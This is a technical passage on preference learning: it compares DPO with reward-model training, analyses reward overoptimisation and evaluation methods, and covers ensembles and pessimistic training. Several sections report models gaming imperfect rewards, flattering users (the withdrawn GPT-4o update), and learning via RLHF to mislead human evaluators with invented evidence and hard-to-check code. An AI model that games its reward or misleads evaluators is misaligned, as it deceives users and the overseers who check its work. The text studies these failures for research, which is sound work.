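Suppose β is 0.1 and a labeler chose the second beach-date summary. If training has so far made that summary 1.5 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the other 0.7 times as probable, their implicit rewards are about 0.04 and −0.04. These rewards imply a 52% probability that the labeler prefers the second summary. To reach the 69% that the reward model predicted in the earlier example, the implicit rewards must differ by 0.8. The odds of the policy generating the second summary rather than the first must then be e⁸, or about 3,000,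 times what they were under the reference policy.

The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the chosen summary becomes half as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss falls even though the policy now writes both less often. The probability they lose goes to other responses, including ones that nobody compared.

### When both routes give the same policy

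Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods have the same optima if developers optimise exactly and the reward class consists of the implicit rewards of the available policies. The fitted reward is then the implicit reward of some policy, and reinforcement learning merely recovers that policy. Their result with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the exact optimum.

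This equivalence holds for any set of comparisons, however small or unrepresentative, but without enough data the shared solution may be a bad one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that both methods reach the best policy when comparisons are unlimited and the reward and policy classes contain the true reward and the best policy.

In practice the classes differ even when both models start from the same network. A reward model computes one score from its representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward is a sum of log ratios over the response's tokens.

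### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that DPO requires broader data coverage than the two-stage method. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. DPO requires global coverage, the uniform coverage described earlier, which limits the density ratio to C_glo. The two-stage method requires only local coverage, which limits the density ratio to C_loc for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

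Song and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. The comparisons therefore determine only the odds between the first two. A policy could move 90% of its probability to the third response and shrink the other two in proportion without changing the DPO loss, although its KL divergence from the reference policy would be infinite. They also show that the problem remains even if the implicit rewards of the first two responses, and not just the difference between them, are nearly right. With β = 0.1, if both rewards are 0.01 too low, the third response still gets a probability of about 10%.

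The two-stage method avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy can't exceed 2R′/β, since a policy further away would have a lower penalised score than the reference policy itself. Let ε be the mean squared error of the fitted or implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. Leaving constants aside, the regret, including the KL penalty, is then at most

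C_glo √ε for DPO and C_loc √ε for the two-stage method.

C_loc is never larger than C_glo, but it can be very large. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 100 nats. A policy within that limit can always give a response that the reference policy gives with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, so C_loc could be as large as e¹⁰⁰. The separation also depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while nothing similar limits the implicit reward in DPO.

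Not all direct methods need global coverage, since the mixed penalty of Huang, Zhan and colleagues removes the requirement.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The result was still worse than PPO's, so poor control of the KL divergence probably explains only part of the gap.

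Moving probability to responses that nobody compared can also be correct. In the earlier example, people compared a plain summary with a detailed one and with a warm one, but never saw one that was both detailed and warm. Suppose the reference policy writes all four kinds equally often, each feature adds 1 to the reward, and β is 1. If the policy is linear in the same features, DPO gives the detailed and warm summary a probability of 53%. The detailed one and the warm one each drop from 25% to 20%, although people preferred both to the plain one. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can extrapolate correctly in this way when the features of the compared responses cover those of the uncompared one.

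### When the reward or the policy is too simple

Shi and colleagues ask what happens when one of the classes can't represent its target. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses, and they include the KL penalty when measuring value.

| Can the reward class represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
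| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can be better |

When the policy class is too simple but the reward class is not, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class for that reward. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different policy.

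*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO leaves the policy worse than it started. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. C's probability is always between the other two, so no value of θ ranks the responses correctly. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally probable and the average reward is 2.

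Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's reward is 1 higher than C's, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β. At β = 1, this lowers the probability of B, the best response, from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. The two-stage method with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because B is better than A. Global coverage holds in this example, since no density ratio can exceed 3, but it doesn't prevent the failure. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data, which is impossible here.

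The example depends on the lopsided choice of pairs. If people compared the three pairs equally often, as they roughly would with responses drawn from the starting policy, DPO would set θ to about −0.4 and raise the average reward to about 2.17. The danger is greatest when developers reuse comparisons collected for another purpose.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. They restrict these numbers to changes in reward that would not, to a first approximation, alter the best available policy. In the example, the extra numbers can account for the high rewards of A and B relative to C, so θ can reflect the difference between A and B. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general chat comparisons, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro exam questions was 39% with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO. When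 they trained it on comparisons from MMLU-Pro itself, its accuracy was 52% with AuxDPO and 47% with DPO.

### A sparse reward and a dense policy

Shi and colleagues argue that policy classes are more likely than reward classes to be too simple, because a policy has to represent more. A reward model scores a finished text, whereas a policy that writes one token at a time must account at each token for how good the possible continuations are.

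The theorem uses responses of two tokens. The first token has d features, of which only k affect the reward, and the reward for the second token depends on a single feature. Learning the reward model therefore requires estimating k weights for the first token. For the policy, the value of a first token also includes an average over the second tokens the reference policy might generate next, and this average can depend on all d features. Learning the policy then requires estimating d weights, even if the policy can represent the best policy exactly.

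When only k of d features affect the reward, the estimation error of DPO with n comparisons is at least of order d/n. A reward model that uses an ideal method for finding the relevant features has an error of order (k log d)/n, ignoring smaller factors. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, reaching a comparable error takes on the order of 4,096 comparisons with DPO and 83 with the reward model.

The ideal method is usually too slow to compute. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its bound is weaker, of order √((k log d)/n). For the same d and k, and ignoring constants, this is lower than the bound for DPO only up to about 200,000 comparisons. The theorem also assumes that both methods are given the correct weights for the second token. Developers don't normally add a sparsity penalty when they fit reward models, so the result applies to ordinary practice only if neural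 networks favour simple rewards without one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did learn from fewer comparisons than implicit ones.

### Are rewards simpler to learn than policies?

Swamy and colleagues had proposed the same idea as a general explanation for the success of the two-stage method. That success is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and scoring new responses with it adds no information about what people want. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to go at every point. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the fitted reward will be fairly simple, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies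 that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

To test this, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts both ways, using the same starting model, comparisons, hyperparameters and DPO loss. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The two-stage version won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data.

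They also looked for evidence of other explanations:

- If the two-stage method won because it stays closer to the reference policy, the gap should have disappeared here, since both versions used the same regulariser.
- If extra samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models were better at using varied data, the advantage should have disappeared on narrow data. When all the compared summaries came from the starting model, a round of training with the reward model still improved a policy that DPO had already trained.
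- Reward models did generalise better to new kinds of responses, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so better generalisation to new responses can't be the whole explanation.

None of these tests rules out a partial contribution. More direct support comes from two tasks where the reward should be no simpler than the policy. When the summaries were two words long, the two-stage method's advantage shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model for ROUGE-L would essentially have to memorise the human summaries, and a policy that had memorised them could write them out.

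Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a model can fit comparisons well without learning to generate good responses. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward model chose correctly on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet its policy never produced a correct cycle. This undermines the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because they have to learn the harder task of generation. Users of DPO, however, need the policy to write good responses and not just to rank them.

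They trace the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. Raising the probability of "yes" can lower the probability of "sure" at the same point in a response, even though the two mean the same. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of these responses, the ordinary reward models were always right, while the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

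The ROUGE-L result also fits this explanation, because that reward measures word overlap. The experiments of Swamy and colleagues therefore support a difference in how easily the two kinds of reward are learned, but they don't settle whether it comes from the complexity of the policy or from its dependence on particular words.

### Choosing between the two

DPO is much simpler than PPO and takes much less compute. It needs two large models in memory instead of four, generates no responses during training and has fewer settings to tune. Its training is also usually more stable. Some of its reported disadvantage may come from poor tuning. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning DPO and got much higher scores than earlier papers had reported, although the two-stage version still scored higher.

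DPO can raise a model's score on one chat benchmark and lower it on another. When Song and colleagues applied it to the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.3% to 30.9%, or from 26.0% to 28.4% after correcting for response length, but the average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.10 to 7.75.

DPO is a sensible choice when computing power is limited, comparisons are plentiful and come from the model about to be trained, and the policy is flexible enough to express people's preferences. It is also safer when the only reward model developers can train is too small to represent those preferences. The extra work of training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it is easier to justify when comparisons are scarce but prompts are plentiful, and when responses are long and the same good answer can be worded in many ways.

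## Judging the trained policy

After training, developers want to know the policy's true value J, or at least whether people prefer its responses to those of the starting model. The easiest estimate to compute is Ĵ, the policy's average score under the reward model. Ĵ usually overestimates J because training selected the policy for a high score under that same model.

### Why the reward model's own score is inflated

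If a reward model scores 100 equally good responses with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response appears about 2.5 points better than it is, as in the earlier example with 100 policies. Scoring it again with the same model doesn't help, because the error is the same. A second scorer with unrelated errors would rate the response correctly on average, even if it were just as noisy.

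If the responses also differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent normal errors the real part is

Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(error) ).

When the two variances are equal, on average half of a score's excess over the mean is true reward. The best-scoring of 100 responses then has a score of about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true reward and the rest is error. In this model, a higher score always means a higher true reward on average. Selecting on random noise therefore explains why the score exaggerates an improvement, but not why true reward would fall. For true reward to fall, the errors must have heavy tails or depend on the kind of response, as when a reward model gives padded responses too high a score.

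Testing on new prompts removes only part of the bias, because it exposes gains from memorising the training prompts but not gains from a general habit such as padding responses.

### The gold-reward experiments

To measure overoptimisation, developers need to know the true quality of many policies at many stages of training. Human labels for all of them would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

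The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d (a − b d) for best-of-N, and R(d) = d (a − b log d) for PPO,

where a and b depend on the proxy. With best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With PPO, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

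These formulas are fits to data, and the one for PPO can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues did test the best-of-N formula on new data, however. They chose it using values of N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a large gain, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making a single pass. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

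PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early. At any KL divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Unlike human labelers, who sometimes contradict themselves and each other, the gold model labels with perfect consistency. It is also built on the same family of language models as the proxies, so they may share errors. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same flaw, the experiment counts it as an improvement and so may understate overoptimisation. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what they would want if they fully understood the response.

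### Later versions of the experiment

The same pattern appears in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising length during training did not prevent the decline.

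Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data size, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe neatly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the value of N up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold reward. The gain at this peak grew roughly as √(log M). On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

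For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

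Aouad and colleagues support the curve with a theorem about responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation s. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound unless there are more comparisons. The theorem therefore explains why improvement stops but not why quality falls.

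In all these experiments, finding the peak requires the gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports peaks of 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO on held-out prompts. A developer without a gold model would need another estimate of true quality to know when to stop.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Developers already have human judgements of the starting model's responses, and they can try to reuse them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, show that if both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy, the new policy's win rate against it is

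½ E[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ],

where y⁺ is the response that the labeler chose. This is half the average density ratio of the winners. If training has not changed the policy, every ratio is 1 and the win rate is 50%. If training has made winning responses more probable, the estimate rises above 50%.

The formula is correct on average, but a few comparisons can dominate the estimate. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 1.05 times as probable, the response's density ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. With 10,000 comparisons, one such response that won its comparison adds about 86 percentage points to the estimated win rate, and two would push the estimate above 100%.

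Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of a T-token response's density ratio as (1 + v)^T − 1, assuming the ratios of the individual tokens are independent and each has variance v. Dividing the number of comparisons by (1 + v)^T gives a rough effective sample size. This divisor is the same average density ratio C(π) that limits how far a reward model can overrate a policy.

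| Typical change in a token's probability | Divisor for 200 tokens | Effective number out of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 61,000 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 14,000 |
| 20% | 2,600 | 39 |
| 30% | 31 million | Less than one |

Reweighting can therefore work after a small update or for short responses, but it quickly becomes unreliable as the policy changes more. When token probabilities typically change by 20%, most responses have a ratio far below 1, and a few enormous ratios bring the average up to 1. A dataset that contains none of those few responses gives a low estimate that looks precise, so the failure can be hard to notice.

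The methods that training algorithms use to reduce this variance don't solve the evaluation problem. Some replace the product of the token ratios with its geometric mean, which is not the correct weight. Zhang and colleagues leave out the ratios of all tokens after the one they are updating. This is valid for updating a single token, but judging a complete response depends on every token in it.

### Doubly robust estimates

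A preference model offers another way to estimate the win rate. Let g(y, y′) be its predicted probability that a person prefers response y to response y′. Any reward model provides such predictions through the Bradley–Terry formula. The direct estimate of the win rate is the average of g(y, y′) over responses y from the new policy and y′ from the old one. This estimate has little variance, but the errors in g carry over to it.

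Xu and colleagues combine the two methods by adding a correction to the direct estimate. Writing w for the density ratio and y⁻ for the rejected response, we can express their correction as the average over the old comparisons of

½ [ w(y⁺) − w(y⁻) ] × [ 1 − g(y⁺, y⁻) ].

The last factor is large when the preference model gave the labeler's choice a low probability. The correction therefore raises the estimate when responses that the new policy favours win unexpectedly, and lowers it when they lose unexpectedly.

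Suppose the reference policy writes plain answers 90% of the time and padded ones 10% of the time, and the trained policy reverses these proportions. People prefer a plain answer to a padded one 70% of the time, so the trained policy's true win rate is 34%. A preference model that wrongly gives padded answers an 80% chance of beating plain ones produces a direct estimate of 74%. With enough comparisons, the correction is −40 points, which brings the estimate to 34%.

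The estimate is called doubly robust because it converges to the right answer if either the preference model g or the reference policy is correct. If g is correct, the labelers' choices differ from its predictions only by chance, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. If the reference policy is correct, the correction removes the error in g. If both are wrong, some error remains. In the example, developers who believed the reference policy padded 20% of its answers would get an estimate of 54%, and the worse policy would still appear better.

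The method comes from causal inference, and *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) traces it to work from 1994. In RLHF, one of the two conditions is often easy to meet, because developers who sampled the compared responses from their own model can calculate the probability of each response exactly. They can't do this for a public dataset with responses from many unknown models.

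Even with the right probabilities, the correction contains the density ratios. A good preference model reduces the variance because the ratios then multiply smaller gaps between predicted and actual choices, but human choices are noisy, so some gaps always remain. Xu and colleagues clip very large ratios when they use the estimate for training, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the preference model's error uncorrected. If the trained policy produces responses that the reference policy never would, the old comparisons contain no information about them.

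### New human comparisons

The most direct solution is to sample responses from the trained policy and ask people to compare them with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. These comparisons need no density ratios, and their precision doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved. If the trained policy wins 55% of 400 independent judgements, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( 0.55 × 0.45 / 400 ) ≈ 0.049,

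or about 5 points. The result is only just distinguishable from an even split. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 judgements.

Repeated judgements of the same pair add less information than judgements of new pairs. Suppose four labelers each judge the same 100 pairs, and judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 judgements then carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 6.7 points.

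Selection can also bias human evaluations. If developers test ten equally good versions of a policy with 400 judgements each, the highest measured win rate will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. They can avoid this bias by choosing a version with one set of prompts and measuring its win rate with another.

A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails on 1% of prompts, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 independent samples is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 samples without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 1%. A policy that fails on one prompt in a thousand would show no failures in such a test 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 samples without a failure. These numbers assume that the evaluators recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit from 300 samples rises to about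 2%.

### Judge models

Language models can compare responses much faster and more cheaply than people, so many of the experiments described so far used them as judges. But a language model judge may share the reward model's errors. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) mentions response length as a known source of bias in such comparisons, and reward models often overrate long responses too.

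In the earlier example with equal variances, the reward model overrated the best-scoring of 100 responses by 1.8 points. If the judge's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's, the judge will overrate this response by 0.9 points on average. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's will not overrate it on average, even if those errors are larger. A less accurate judge from a different model family, trained on different data, can therefore detect overoptimisation better than a more accurate one that resembles the reward model.

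A judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses is weak evidence that it can judge an optimised policy. Developers can have people label a sample of the trained policy's comparisons and use those labels to correct the judge's win rate. For example, suppose a judge gives the policy a win rate of 62% over 10,000 comparisons. If people label 400 of these and their labels give a win rate 7 points lower than the judge's on the same 400, the corrected estimate is 55%.

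The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it may not save much human labour. If the judge and the labelers agree on 90% of the comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 human judgements alone. If they agree on only 73%, the rate at which the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another, the margin is 5.1 points, so the judge doesn't improve this simple estimate.

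### Policies that convince without being right

Human evaluators can share the reward model's errors too, since the reward model learned from human preferences. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Lambert uses this case to illustrate how preference data can give too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

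*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted either to judgements of such arguments or to general chatbot preferences. In the second task, another model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs had mostly written simple tests of their own.

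For each task, the researchers had people judge answers to 250 questions, produced before and after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
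|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

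Later evidence weakens the conclusion that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. In most cases, neither the policy nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

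Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the passages with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but again cut the passages short for the policy and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model.

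In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that many developers shorten long inputs because they lack computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. This fairly describes some tasks, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented its training as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

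The human results still show that approval can rise without correctness when the reward depends on how convincing an answer looks. The results for the passages are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-designed training. The programming result is somewhat stronger. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they say they would be surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

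### An evaluation that could reveal overoptimisation

Testing only the finished policy can show that it is better than the starting model, but not whether an earlier version was better still. Developers have to compare versions from several stages of training to find where performance peaked.

1. Before training, set aside two groups of prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will see. Use one to choose a version of the policy and the other to measure the chosen version.
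2. Save versions at increasing KL divergence from the starting model, including at least one trained well past the planned stopping point.
3. Have each version and the starting model answer the same prompts. Show the responses in random order, without their sources, to labelers who did not produce the training data.
4. On the same pairs, calculate the win rate that the reward model predicts, by averaging σ of the score differences. An overconfident reward model may predict too high a win rate from the start, so look for a gap that widens as training continues.
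5. Include tasks with answers that experts or programs can check, and record approval and correctness separately. Give some evaluators more time and the full source material to see whether their verdicts change.
6. Estimate the rate of rare failures from a random sample. Separately, inspect the responses with the highest scores and the largest density ratios, where the reward model's errors are most likely to have influenced training.
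7. Compare the most promising versions directly with each other. If one truly wins 55% of the time, about 780 independent judgements give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose the reward model predicts win rates of 60%, 72% and 85% for three successive versions of the policy, but the win rates from human judgements are 59%, 66% and 58%, with 400 judgements per version. The fall from 66% to 58% exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about 7 points, so the third version is probably overoptimised. If the last two human win rates had instead been 66% and 64%, the widening gap between predicted and human win rates would show that the reward model was overestimating the gains, but the 2-point fall would be too small to show whether quality had started to decline.

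## Reducing the damage from distribution shift

If people's preference for a policy peaks and then declines during training, developers can go back to the version at the peak. To improve on that version, they have to deal with the reward model's errors on the responses the policy now produces. They can train more cautiously, reweight the comparisons they already have, or pay people to compare the current policy's responses.

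| Remedy | Extra cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of reward models | Training and running several reward models | The models make different errors |
| Adversarial reward, which reduces to DPO plus a supervised loss | Very little | The comparisons cover a good policy |
| Regret-robust training | Little computation, but a more reliable reward model for setting it up | A rough idea of how large the reward errors are |
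| Reweighting old comparisons | Refitting the reward model several times | The old comparisons include responses like the current policy's |
| New comparisons | Human labels in every round | Labelers judge the new responses correctly |

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. If each of n models has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

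s² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ).

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models cuts the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 77%, and adding more models can't cut it below 71%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models judging Reddit summaries, the average accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of the same 16 responses. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, and they tended to overrate the same responses. Disagreement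 grew as the policy trained.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five models at a time, using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, a model that adds 10 to all its scores for a prompt will never supply the minimum, even for the response it ranks lowest. They therefore added a small penalty during fitting that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Ensembles worked better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. The minimum did worse than the other rules.

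Even the best ensembles had errors that all five members shared. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused a formulaic answer format.

Ensemble members share errors mainly because they learn from the same comparisons. If longer summaries usually win because they contain more information, length predicts the labels about as well as information does, and every member may learn to reward length. Changing the random seed doesn't remove this pattern from the data. Members with the same pretraining also start from the same internal features, so they are likely to miss the same distinctions.

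Subtracting the members' disagreement from the score does not solve this. The expected variance between members is (1 − ρ)s², so an error they all share produces no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Choosing comparisons by that uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random.

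*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a large enough ensemble of reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share an error, the ensemble converges to a reward that still contains it. The paper also shows that the harm from a reward error can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, so a modest shared error can do a lot of damage when the KL penalty is weak (small β).

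### Training against an unfavourable reward

The pessimistic methods described earlier search over all plausible reward functions, which is usually too hard to compute. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that is easy to run. They choose the policy π that maximises

min over r of { η ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + ℓ(r)/n }.

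Here ℓ(r)/n is the average Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function r on the n comparisons, E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline policy's responses, and η sets the degree of caution. The minimum is reached by a reward function that fits the comparisons fairly well but gives the policy a low average reward relative to the baseline. Lowering the reward of a response that often won its comparisons would increase the loss, but the reward of a response that nobody compared can be lowered without increasing the loss, so the policy gains little by moving towards such responses.

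Under certain conditions, the maximum and the minimum can trade places. For each r, the best policy is then the exact maximiser of the KL-penalised reward, and its penalised value is the average of β log Z(x). Writing r in terms of this policy, as in DPO, makes the log Z(x) terms cancel. What remains to minimise is

DPO loss + ηβ E[ −log π(y | x) ], with y from the baseline policy.

The added term is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the labelers' preferred responses as the baseline, so the method needs no extra data.

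The paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison, which a won against b. Making b's probability zero is enough to minimise DPO's loss, so DPO may give half the probability to c, the worst response. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to a. That is the best response, but the result depends on one noisy comparison. The true rewards for a and b are 1 and 0.5, so b would win 38% of the time, and the method would then always answer b.

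Their theorem requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, and the regret shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a reward class that contains the true reward. The bound grows with the square of the coverage coefficient and contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 22,000 when R = 5. Exchanging the maximum and minimum also requires a condition on the reward class that linear rewards satisfy but neural networks generally do not.

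The measured gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models with and without the supervised term. GPT-4 preferred the versions with the term in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 prompts per model, the margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The term did keep the preferred responses more probable during training, which is expected because it directly rewards raising their probability.

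### Guarding against regret instead of low value

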